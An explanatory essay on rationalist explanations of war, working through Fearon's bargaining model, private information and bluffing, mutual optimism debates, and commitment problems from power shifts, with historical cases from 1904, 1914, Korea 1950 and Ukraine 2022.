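# Private Information and Misjudged Power Shifts as Causes of War

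## War as a failure to reach a bargain

States sometimes go to war because one of them misjudges how strong a rival is or will become. Political scientists who study this cause mostly treat war as a failed negotiation, in which two governments fight over territory or a sphere of influence that they could have divided by agreement. Bad information about the other side's strength is one possible reason they fail to agree. For example, American alarms over Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s turned out to be false, and some writers now worry about similar misjudgments over artificial intelligence.

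The bargaining view has older roots, but much of the current work builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article by the political scientist Fearon (1995). Fearon began from the observation that wars keep happening even though they destroy lives and wealth. However a war ends, the two sides could have agreed on the same outcome beforehand and avoided those losses. Economists call such a result inefficient *ex post*, meaning that, looking back, both parties could have done better. Many historians saw nothing odd in war, since leaders often judge it to be worth the losses, but Fearon thought they had missed this puzzle. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement that both preferred, not just why fighting looked attractive to one of them.

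### The bargaining range

In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they do not agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus the $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Such splits exist because fighting would cost the players $40 in total.

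The general version has two states, A and B, dividing a good worth 1. A's share is x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both greater than zero, whoever wins. A's expected payoff from war is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a

and B's, by the same reasoning, is 1 − p − b. A does better in peace whenever x is greater than p − a. B does better in peace whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which rearranges to x < p + b. Every share for A between p − a and p + b leaves both states better off than war would. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

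Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so A will accept any share above 0.5 and B any share above 0.3. The bargaining range, measured as A's share, runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If they settle in the middle, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, which is 0.1 more than each would expect from war.

The balance of power determines where the range lies, but not whether it exists. If A's chance of winning were 0.95, A would hold out for at least 0.85, and B, for whom war would now be worth less than nothing, would give up the entire good rather than fight. Peace would still be possible, though on terms that are very bad for B. The cost terms a and b measure the losses of war relative to the value of what the states are fighting over, so a skirmish over something that neither government much wants is costly in this sense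 even if few people die in it. Two states that care intensely about the prize might have costs of only 0.01 each, and the range would then shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions. First, both states know that there is one true value of p, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither state likes to gamble with stakes this large, so each would prefer half the good for certain to a coin toss for all or nothing (Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the states can divide the good at any point.

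Indivisibility looks like the weakest of these explanations. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be divided. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle explain a war between rational states, but he doubted that it explains many. Governments can pay each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, or trade concessions across issues. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Two kings of Spain could have alternated every three years. Custom and domestic politics made that unworkable, and Fearon argued that obstacles of this kind, rather than the nature of the prize, are usually what prevent a compromise.

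### Anarchy, expected gain and anger

The existence of a bargaining range undermines several common explanations of war. One is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, argued that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon replied that anarchy explains why states are free to fight but not why they would choose an option that leaves both worse off. Even without a world government, A and B can see that a deal giving them 0.6 and 0.4 is better for both than a war giving them 0.5 and 0.3.

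A state's expectation of gain is not enough to cause war either. Say that A currently holds 0.4 of the good. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A would gain by fighting, and a historian could truthfully record that its leaders expected to gain from war. But war is worth only 0.3 to B, so B would rather let A's share rise to 0.55 and keep 0.45. A's threat should therefore lead B to make a concession. The two states also cannot both prefer war to the same status quo as long as they agree on p, because A's current share would have to be both below 0.5 and above 0.7.

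An angry state may care more about winning or mind its losses less. Either change lowers its cost term and narrows the bargaining range, which makes a deal easier to miss, but the range still contains deals. For anger to eliminate the range, a state would have to enjoy fighting for its own sake, as what Fearon called a "consumption good", and enjoy it more than the other side suffers from it. If A gained 0.15 in satisfaction from war instead of bearing a cost, it would demand at least 0.75, B would concede at most 0.7, and they would fight.

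Anger may play a part in real wars, and leaders may start wars whose losses fall on other people. Fearon had no doubt that such causes were important, but he left them out to see what could still produce a war between governments that reason well and take all the losses into account.

Two explanations remain. The first is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and because it has reason to bluff or to hide its strength, its statements about itself are hard to believe. A government that cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak may demand more than a strong opponent will concede. The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and will want to. This can happen even when the two states agree completely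 about where the bargaining range lies. The danger arises when one of them expects a decline in its power that is large relative to the cost of a war.

### Strength, trajectory and belief

Both explanations depend on how strong the two states are, but strength can mean several things. A state's current strength is what it could bring to a war that began now. Its capability trajectory is the expected path of its strength over time. Evidence about one may reveal little about the other. For example, a count of the bombers on a rival's airfields is evidence of its current strength, while a half-built aircraft factory is mostly evidence of its trajectory. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war between them, so it depends on both states. If two rivals both double their armies, each has a rising trajectory, but their chances of winning may not change.

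When p changes, the bargaining range moves with it. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and costs stay the same, the range shifts from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.7 and 0.9. Both states would have accepted a division that gave A 0.6 before the shift, but now A would rather fight, and B must give up at least another 0.1 to keep the peace. B can anticipate this only if it correctly judges how A's power is changing.

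Levy pointed out in *Preventive War* that formal models treat power as one undifferentiated quantity, whereas governments have usually feared something more specific. German leaders in 1914 worried most about the army Russia would have by 1917. Japan in 1941 worried about its shortage of resources and an American economy it could not keep up with. In the mid-1930s, France watched the German army and Britain watched the German air force. Two observers of the same rival can therefore predict different changes in its power because they are measuring different parts of it.

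Uncertainty, private information and misperception also need to be distinguished. A state is uncertain about its rival when it considers a range of values possible, as when B thinks that A's chance of winning is between 0.5 and 0.7. A may be just as unsure, for instance if a new weapon has not yet been used in battle, and this shared uncertainty need not stop them from bargaining based on the average. A has private information if it knows something that B does not, for example if A has learned from secret trials of the weapon that the figure is 0.7, while B still knows only the range. A misperception is a false belief about a rival, whether or not it was reasonable given the evidence, such as B's belief that the figure is 0.5 when it is 0.7.

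The three often occur together, since a well-kept secret makes wrong guesses more likely, but they can also occur separately. B may know that A is hiding something, keep an open mind about what it is, and hold no false belief. Or B may misread A's published figures although A is hiding nothing. "Misperception" implies no blame here, so it also covers an analyst who reasons correctly from thin evidence and still gets the answer wrong.

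### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to grow stronger and a later war to go worse. It starts a preemptive war because it believes the enemy is about to attack and it wants the advantage of moving first. Journalists and politicians often use the two words interchangeably, but the motives differ. A preventive attacker fears decline over years, which Levy says brings weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands from the rival and perhaps a war on worse terms. A preemptive attacker fears an attack within days or hours and would have preferred no war.

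A government that wants war to block a rival's rise can wait for the rival to move first, unlike one whose main concern is to strike first. In the account of 1914 that Levy follows, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, and they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

Fearon compared the preemptive case to two gunslingers. Each would rather both live than face a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust a truce. In the model, a first-strike advantage means that A's chance of winning depends on who attacks first. Suppose it is 0.75 if A does and 0.45 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. A will then leave B alone only if A's share is at least 0.65, and B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most 0.55. No division satisfies both, although both would still prefer a fair split to a fight in which neither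 had the advantage of surprise. In general, no stable deal exists once the gap between the two probabilities (here 0.3) exceeds the combined costs of war (here 0.2).

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often reach that size. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other causes of war more dangerous.

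Preventive motives seem to matter more often. Fearon cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy was more cautious, probably rightly. He could think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, and he preferred to treat prevention as a motive that contributes to war rather than as a type of war. He also noted that even a limited power shift can create this motive if it carries the rival across a threshold, without the rival being about to overtake anyone. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is an example.

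In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy traced the preventive motive for war to leaders' perceptions that their state is losing ground to a rising adversary. He expected its strength to depend on how fast they think their state is declining, how far behind they think it will end up, and how likely they think a future war is. These are all forecasts, so a mistaken forecast of decline can produce the motive as readily as an accurate one.

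### Power transition theory

The best-known theory of war and changing power is older than Fearon's model. A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* in 1980. In their theory, the international system is a hierarchy with a dominant state at the top, and major war becomes most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order grows faster than the dominant state and draws level with it. Researchers commonly count 80 per cent of the dominant state's capabilities as parity. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed the later research and counted some of it as real progress, including Douglas Lemke's multiple hierarchy model, which extends the theory to regional hierarchies. They saw signs of degeneration in the work on when these wars start, who starts them and by what mechanism. The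 United States also overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them, which is awkward for the theory.

A more important gap for the study of misjudged power is how leaders know that a transition is under way. Scholars can compare a century of data on steel output, energy use and military spending to find the year in which one state overtook another, but a government has to judge while the shift is still happening, and its rival may not want it to judge correctly. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that an established power finds it hard to identify a challenger accurately, partly because a rising state may accommodate the dominant one to limit early hostility. A rival's observability is how accurately an outsider can estimate its present strength and trajectory.

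Much of the statistical research relies on data from the Correlates of War project, whose indicators capture sudden changes in power poorly. Levy gives four examples: the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which worried Japan before it attacked Russia in 1904; the army and railway reforms that Russia was due to finish by 1917; the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955; and the Iraqi nuclear programme. Each arguably gave some government a motive for preventive war.

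## Private information about strength and the incentive to misrepresent it

Two states that reason well and would both prefer to settle can still go to war because one government does not know how strong its rival is today. This can happen even when neither state is rising or declining.

### Gambling on a weak opponent

State A demands a share of the disputed good, and state B must either accept or fight. War costs each side 0.1. B's army may be weak or strong, and B knows which it is but A does not. The bargaining range therefore depends on something that only B knows:

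| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Value of war to A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Value of war to B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bargaining range (A's share) | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If A demands 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong. If A demands 0.8, a weak B accepts, but a strong B refuses and A gets a war worth only 0.3 to it. A has no reason to demand something in between, such as 0.6, because a strong B would still fight and a weak B would concede less.

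Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B is strong. On average, the high demand is worth

(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.5q

to A. This is more than the safe 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. If A puts the chance of a strong B at 0.3, for example, it expects 0.65 from demanding 0.8 and takes the gamble. War then comes whenever B is in fact strong. A gets 0.3 from that war when it could have had 0.5 in peace.

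A's gamble is reasonable. With q at 0.3, it succeeds seven times in ten, and always making the safe demand would give a lot away to weak opponents. Fearon found the same trade-off in a model in which A seizes some territory and B decides whether to go to war over it. The more A takes, the better off it is if B acquiesces, but the greater the risk that B fights. The cost of fighting restrains A. If war cost A 0.35 instead of 0.1, it would gamble only when q was below 0.4.

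### Why B cannot simply tell the truth

B could in principle end the uncertainty by telling A how strong it is. Fearon therefore did not accept ignorance about a rival as a full explanation of war. Two governments that want to avoid a war have good reason to share what they know, so a full explanation must also show what stops them. Similarly, economists who study lawsuits first attributed costly trials to the two sides' different expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to what each side privately knew about its own case.

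In the example, B has a reason to misrepresent its strength because it also wants a good deal. A demands 0.8 if it believes that B is weak, leaving B with 0.2, but only 0.5 if it believes that B is strong. A weak B therefore gains 0.3 by passing itself off as strong, so it will say that it is strong. A strong B will say so too, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved more generally that when making a statement does not itself lower B's payoff, A makes the same demand whatever B says (unless A picks among its demands at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles were bluffs of this sort.

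The July crisis of 1914 shows how the possibility of bluffing can make true warnings useless. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but the German government had already discounted it. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that France and Britain might commit themselves to Russia because they took German mobilisation for a bluff. He also did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with its proposal for a mediation conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July,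 when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down. These governments mostly misjudged one another's willingness to fight rather than their military strength, but the possibility of bluffing makes claims about either hard to believe.

To be believed, B has to do something that a weak B would not want to copy. In the example, the action would have to leave a weak B worse off by more than the 0.3 it would gain from a successful bluff. Fearon's list of such actions includes building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. Many such actions distinguish strong states from weak ones because they carry a real risk of war, which a strong state fears less. Costly signals can therefore make war more likely even as they convey information. In the extreme case, the signal is war itself.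 A rising state may fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and a state that seems to be in decline may fight to prove that it is not.

### Hiding strength

States also have reasons to look weaker than they are. If a state reveals a new weapon or a war plan, its rival may find a way to counter it. Fearon (1995) noted this incentive but said nobody had yet worked out its logic. Slantchev did so for one kind of crisis in *Feigning Weakness* (2010), starting from the Chinese intervention in the Korean War.

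In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to send its forces into North Korea and unify Korea. China wanted to prevent this. But its warnings came through state media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, and it made no visible preparations for a large war. American officials concluded that China was unlikely to intervene. In late November their Far East Command still estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. In fact China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They had marched over mountain roads and hidden during the day, under orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. General MacArthur began what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

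China hid the army that might have deterred the Americans, which is odd if it wanted to deter them. The advantage of surprise does not fully explain the choice, because a government that would rather prevent a war than win one should be willing to give up surprise. Slantchev argues that China could not be sure deterrence would work. If it had revealed its army and the Americans had come anyway, UN aircraft might have destroyed the Chinese troops before they reached the front, and the United States might have sent a larger force.

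In Slantchev's model, one state knows whether it is weak or strong and makes a demand. Its opponent can accept, or it can refuse and then decide whether to mobilise extra forces. Slantchev did not specify numbers, but suppose that mobilising costs the opponent 0.1 and cuts a strong state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, but a weak state's only from 0.4 to 0.35. Mobilising is then worth the cost only against a strong state, and the opponent will mobilise if it believes there is at least a one-third chance that it faces one. A strong state that has managed to look weak therefore goes to war with a 0.7 chance of winning instead of 0.5.

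Slantchev showed that a strong state will sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak one. If the opponent accepts, the strong state gets less than it could have. If the opponent refuses, the opponent faces a stronger army than it has prepared for. The absence of a costly signal is therefore not proof of weakness, although the American government treated it roughly that way when judging China in 1950. Slantchev's account assumes that Chinese leaders would have preferred deterrence to war. Some historians have argued that they were eager to fight, which would leave little to explain, but Slantchev rejects that view.

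### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's example of misjudged strength is the Russo-Japanese War, in which both incentives seem to have been at work. Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria during 1903. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war, which they saw as a waste of resources in the wrong part of the world, but they made no serious concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. They were almost certain that Russia would win if Japan attacked, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided on war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning therefore added up to well over 1.

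Japan had information that Russia lacked. Its intelligence service had given it a good picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. It also knew far more than the European powers about what a decade of reform, training and investment had done for its largely untested army, though Britain, its new ally, knew Japan's forces better than the other Europeans did. This is good evidence for Fearon's reading, since it suggests that access to information accounted for at least part of the difference in views.

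According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the Russo-Japanese War closely agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. Japan would therefore have gained if the Russians had understood how strong it was. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the Japanese army, because a weak Japan would have had an incentive to bluff by making the same claims. Japan could have made its claims more convincing by explaining how it intended to win, but it had an incentive to conceal its plans because revealing them would have helped Russia counter them and lost Japan the advantage of striking first.

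Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. The historian Ian Nish suggested that this may have come from Japan's policy of secrecy, but prejudice would have produced the same low estimate, and it is hard to tell the two apart. The chief of staff's estimate applied only to an immediate attack. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, which would let it bring more troops east, so Japan was worried about a power shift as well as Russia's refusal to compromise. Private information explains why Russia conceded so little, but it does not fully explain why Japan attacked when it did.

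### Do wars begin when both sides are optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Political scientists call this the mutual optimism explanation. If A expects to win with probability p and B expects to win with probability r, A will hold out for a share of at least p − a and B for at least r − b, where a and b are their respective costs of war. No division can satisfy both if p + r exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs. For instance, if the Russians put their chances at 0.9 and the Japanese put theirs at 0.5, the sum exceeds 1 by 0.4, so combined costs of 0.2 would leave no room for a deal.

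Blainey attributed the optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", although scholars often treat his argument as a rationalist one. Fearon distinguished three sources of disagreement about strength. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or one side may know something that the other does not. Only the last of these, private information, is compatible with full rationality, because rational people, as usually defined, reach the same estimate from the same evidence.

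Fearon also pointed out that war does not require disagreement about strength. Suppose both governments know that A would win with probability 0.5 and that war would cost A 0.1, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.4. B will concede up to 0.6 if its cost is 0.1 and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.4. A again gambles on the higher demand if it thinks the chance that B has the lower cost is below 0.6, and war follows when B does have the lower cost.

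In 2007, Fey and Ramsay raised a more fundamental objection in *Mutual Optimism and War*, arguing that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to fight. They illustrated the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide at the same time whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins a point from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

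At first sight, Alice should play if she has a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons in the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4. A 4 can then do no better than tie, so both players should decline with one. Now anyone who agrees must have a 5 or a 6, so they should decline with a 5 too. Two players with sixes would tie and lose the fee, so neither ever plays. In the same way, a government that sees its rival ready to fight should conclude that the rival has seen something encouraging, and lower its estimate of its own chances until it prefers to settle. Fey and Ramsay showed that this still holds for leaders who make certain mistakes in processing information, such as taking reports at face value.

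The proof assumes that war happens only if both states choose to stand firm, and that either can opt for a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay wanted a setting in which peace would prevail without mutual optimism, so that any war could be attributed to mutual optimism. They did not claim that every crisis fits these assumptions.

Slantchev and Tarar (2010) replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War* that optimism leads to war through mechanisms the proof leaves out, namely costly signalling and the kind of gamble A takes when it demands 0.8. They considered two of the proof's assumptions implausible and found that if either is relaxed, sufficiently optimistic states sometimes fight.

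The main disagreement is over whether one state can keep the peace by itself. It can in the dice game, where either player can decline, but not in the offer example. When B refuses to concede 0.8, A infers that B is strong, as Fey and Ramsay describe, and A would now much rather take 0.5 than fight. But A has made a final demand and can no longer withdraw it. If A could always withdraw the demand after a refusal, a weak B would refuse too, and A would gain nothing by making it. A threat is therefore useful only if the state making it gives up some of its freedom to back down. Since states do start wars against opponents that want peace, Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions seem closer to most real crises.

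But Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, found that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war in models where either side can start one, so this does not make Blainey right. The offer example shows why it is not necessary. If A thinks that B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.55. A strong B puts its chance at 0.6. These add up to 1.15, and the excess of 0.15 is less than the combined costs of war, 0.2, so each side expects to do better from a settlement that gives A between 0.45 and 0.5 than from war. A demands 0.8 anyway, because the chance of a larger share is worth the risk of war, and the strong B fights.

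### Which kinds of uncertainty make war unavoidable

In the offer example, A makes a single demand and B cannot make a counteroffer. The war may depend on these rules. Results in bargaining theory often change with such details, and governments have no fixed rules for bargaining in a crisis. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore asked what could happen under any bargaining procedure in which each state can reject a settlement and fight.

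The argument uses a tool from economics called the revelation principle. Any negotiation, however complicated, leads to some outcome for each combination of weak and strong states. It could be replaced by a simple procedure in which each state privately reports whether it is weak or strong, and a neutral party imposes the outcome the negotiation would have reached. If each state was acting in its own interest in the original negotiation, neither can gain by lying in the simple procedure. So if no truthful procedure of this kind always ends in peace, no negotiation does either.

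Whether any procedure can guarantee peace depends on what the states are uncertain about. Some procedure can if they agree about relative strength and are unsure only about each other's costs. In the case above, where A would win with probability 0.5 and war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.4, an arbitrator could propose an equal split. A would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war, and B would also do better than by fighting, whatever its costs. The proposal does not depend on how resolute B is, so B gains nothing by lying about it. But Fey and Ramsay showed that a procedure carries some risk of war whenever it lets a more resolute state expect a better result than a less resolute one.

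Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Any arrangement that always keeps the peace must give a weak B as much as a strong B, since otherwise the weak B would pretend to be strong. In the original example, a strong B will not accept less than 0.5, so every B must get at least 0.5 and A can get no more than 0.5. But if A thinks that B is strong with probability only 0.2, war is worth 0.54 to A on average, and it will not agree. No mediator or sequence of offers can solve this problem. Fey and Ramsay's general condition compares the combined costs of war with the difference between two averages:

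- the chance that the strongest possible A would win, averaged over the types of B it might face
- the chance that A would win against the strongest possible B, averaged over A's own possible types

If the combined costs are smaller than the difference, no procedure can guarantee peace. Here the averages are 0.64 and 0.4 (A has only one type), so the difference is 0.24, which is larger than the combined costs of 0.2.

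By the same calculation, the problem arises in this example whenever q is below one third. When q is between one third and 0.6, the outcome depends on the procedure. If A can issue a final demand, it will gamble. But if q is 0.5, for example, an arbitrator could propose 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, and both would accept, since war would be worth 0.45 to A and at most 0.5 to B.

A rich third party could also pay for peace. With q at 0.2, A wants 0.54 and a strong B wants 0.5, so the third party would have to add only 0.04 to the good to satisfy both. The required subsidy grows as the costs of war fall relative to the stakes. If war is costly enough, no subsidy is needed, but Fey and Ramsay thought that the combined costs of real wars rarely exceed the value of what the states are fighting over. A nuclear war might well be an exception.

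Fey and Ramsay give one historical example of uncertainty about resolve and one of uncertainty about strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria were sure that Israel would defend itself but unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. The theorems address whether some procedure could rule out wars of either kind, not how often such wars should occur. Even so, they suggest that misjudged strength is a harder problem to solve than misjudged resolve, because better diplomacy cannot always remove the danger of war.

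### Ukraine before February 2022

In all these models, uncertainty makes war more likely by leading a state to take a risk it would have avoided with better information. Ukraine's behaviour before the Russian invasion does not fit this pattern well. Russia held large exercises near the Ukrainian border in April and September 2021 and left some units in place afterwards. Ukraine could not be sure what Russia intended. It could have mobilised, or even struck first, but it played down American warnings and held a drill with 8,500 troops. When the invasion came, many Ukrainian units were not in their defensive positions.

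Two other kinds of uncertainty help to explain this restraint. First, Ukrainian leaders did not know what type of war Russia was planning. In late 2021 they mainly feared a coup or an assassination, and they later expected a concentrated attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had gone on since 2014. Mobilisation would have helped against a full invasion, but it could have made subversion easier by damaging the economy and frightening the public. President Zelensky said in an August 2022 interview that open warnings would have cost the country $7 billion a month. Second, Ukrainian leaders did not know how Russia would respond to mobilisation. Russia could have postponed its attack and forced Ukraine to keep its army mobilised indefinitely. A visible build-up might also have given Russia a pretext to attack, as Georgia's shelling of South Ossetia had in 2008.

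Ukraine did not know how much help it would get. It had no security guarantees, European governments disagreed about sanctions, and American officials doubted that it could hold out for long. A weak state that may have to fight alone has good reason not to provoke a stronger one.

Some of Ukraine's restraint has a simpler explanation. At least one senior intelligence official refused to believe Russia would invade until hours before it did, and a government that does not expect an attack has little reason to prepare for one. Ukraine was also the weaker side and was not making demands, so its position was closer to B's than to A's. Its caution is evidence of how a threatened state may respond to uncertainty, but much weaker evidence of how a stronger state will behave when deciding how much to demand.

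## Foreseen and hidden shifts in power

A declining state may launch a preventive war against a rising one even when both governments know exactly how the balance of power between them is changing. But uncertainty changes which states come under attack, because a government that has to guess how fast its rival is gaining power may attack one that is hardly gaining any.

### A shift that both sides foresee

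Suppose states A and B divide a good worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles the division in both. A would win a war now with probability 0.8. B is growing, and by the second period A's probability of winning will be p2. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens. Both states know all this.

If A attacks now, it expects

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

If A waits, the most that B can give it in the first period is the whole good, worth 1. In the second period B will concede only what A could get by fighting then, which is p2 − 0.1. The best peace is therefore worth

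1 + p2 − 0.1 = 0.9 + p2

to A, and A attacks if p2 is below 0.6. If p2 is 0.4, for example, the best peace is worth only 1.3.

This war is wasteful because both states would do better under an agreement that gave A 0.8 of the good in each period. War gives A 1.5 and B 0.3, while the agreement would give A 1.6 and B 0.4. But in the second period, B will need to concede only 0.3 to keep A from fighting, and nobody can make B hand over the promised 0.8. A foresees this and attacks while it is still strong. This is the commitment problem in its simplest form, and neither state has private information.

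Fearon worked out the same logic for an infinite series of periods. In his model the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. He gave the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over American policy, even though it would not have invaded the United States.

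In 1914, Austrian and German leaders likewise feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary's stability. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, since Austria would have had to put up with a more assertive Russia whatever Russia had said earlier. He did not think this explained the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a refusal.

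A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its growth. In the example, B gets only 0.3 from a war now. If it could limit its growth so that p2 fell no lower than 0.6, A would have no reason to attack and B would still get 0.5 in the second period. Fearon interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to start a preventive war. This works only if the sources of power can be transferred, as provinces can.

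### How large the shift has to be

The threshold of 0.6 assumes that B can dictate terms in the second period. If A could make the final demand instead, it would get p2 + 0.1 and would attack only if p2 were below 0.4. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition that gives this lower figure. War follows if the amount the rising state can secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting now.

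Here the surplus is 2 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. B can secure 0.3 by fighting now or 0.9 − p2 by fighting in the second period, an increase of 0.6 − p2. If p2 is below 0.4, the increase exceeds the surplus and no way of bargaining will keep the peace. If p2 is between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome depends on who sets the terms.

The length of the future also matters in Fearon's version, because B can make large concessions only until the shift occurs, while A's loss continues in every later period. Suppose that A values each period's good at nine tenths of the one before and bears the cost of 0.1 only once. A will then attack if its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to below about 0.78, a very small shift. Powell assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of the good's value. If this fraction is a tenth and the states are very patient, only a sudden shift of more than 11 percentage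 points leads to war. If it is a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 points. The danger of a given shift depends heavily on whether the damage from war is temporary or permanent.

The speed of a power shift matters because a rising state can compensate its rival step by step if the shift is gradual. With a tenth of the value at risk, a sudden shift of 30 points causes war, but three separate shifts of 10 points need not.

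Powell argued that the same mechanism explains preemptive war. If a state passes up the chance to strike first, its rival may strike instead, so the first state's chance of winning can drop suddenly even if neither side is growing stronger. He also reclassified indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, since states could draw lots for them but the loser may not accept the result.

These models assume that a war permanently settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, suppose that a war in the first period settled only that period and B kept growing afterwards. A would get 0.7 from the war and p2 − 0.1 later, which is always worse than getting 1 now and the same amount later, so A would never attack. The argument for preventive war is therefore strongest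 when an attack can destroy the source of the rival's growth or remove its government, and weaker when it would only delay that growth.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Expected shifts in power help predict conflict, but they account for less than one per cent of the variation in it. Large foreseen shifts often end in concessions. Britain, for example, gave up influence in the Western Hemisphere as American power grew.

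### Growth that only the rising state can see

Now suppose that only B knows how fast it is growing. Fast growth will reduce A's chance of winning to 0.4 and slow growth will reduce it to 0.7. The best peace is worth 1.3 to A if B is growing fast and 1.6 if B is growing slowly. War is worth 1.5 either way, so if A knew B's growth rate, it would attack a fast grower and leave a slow grower alone.

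Let g be the probability, in A's view, that B is growing fast. Waiting is worth

1.3g + 1.6(1 − g) = 1.6 − 0.3g

on average, and A attacks if g is above one third. If g is 0.4, A attacks although B is probably growing slowly. In six out of ten such cases the victim is a slow grower, and A would have done better to wait. But A has not reasoned badly. Attacking a slow grower costs A 0.1 compared with peace, while sparing a fast grower costs it 0.2, so A should attack even when the danger is less likely than not.

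B cannot solve this problem by telling A how fast it is growing. B gets 0.3 from war whether it is growing fast or slowly. If it keeps the peace by conceding all of the first period's good, it still gets 0.4 in the second period if it is growing slowly and 0.7 if it is growing fast. Both types do better than they would in war, so both will claim to be growing slowly, and A learns nothing from the claim. This incentive to understate future growth is the opposite of the usual incentive to exaggerate present strength. A rising state may want its rival to think that it is strong now but will not be much stronger later.

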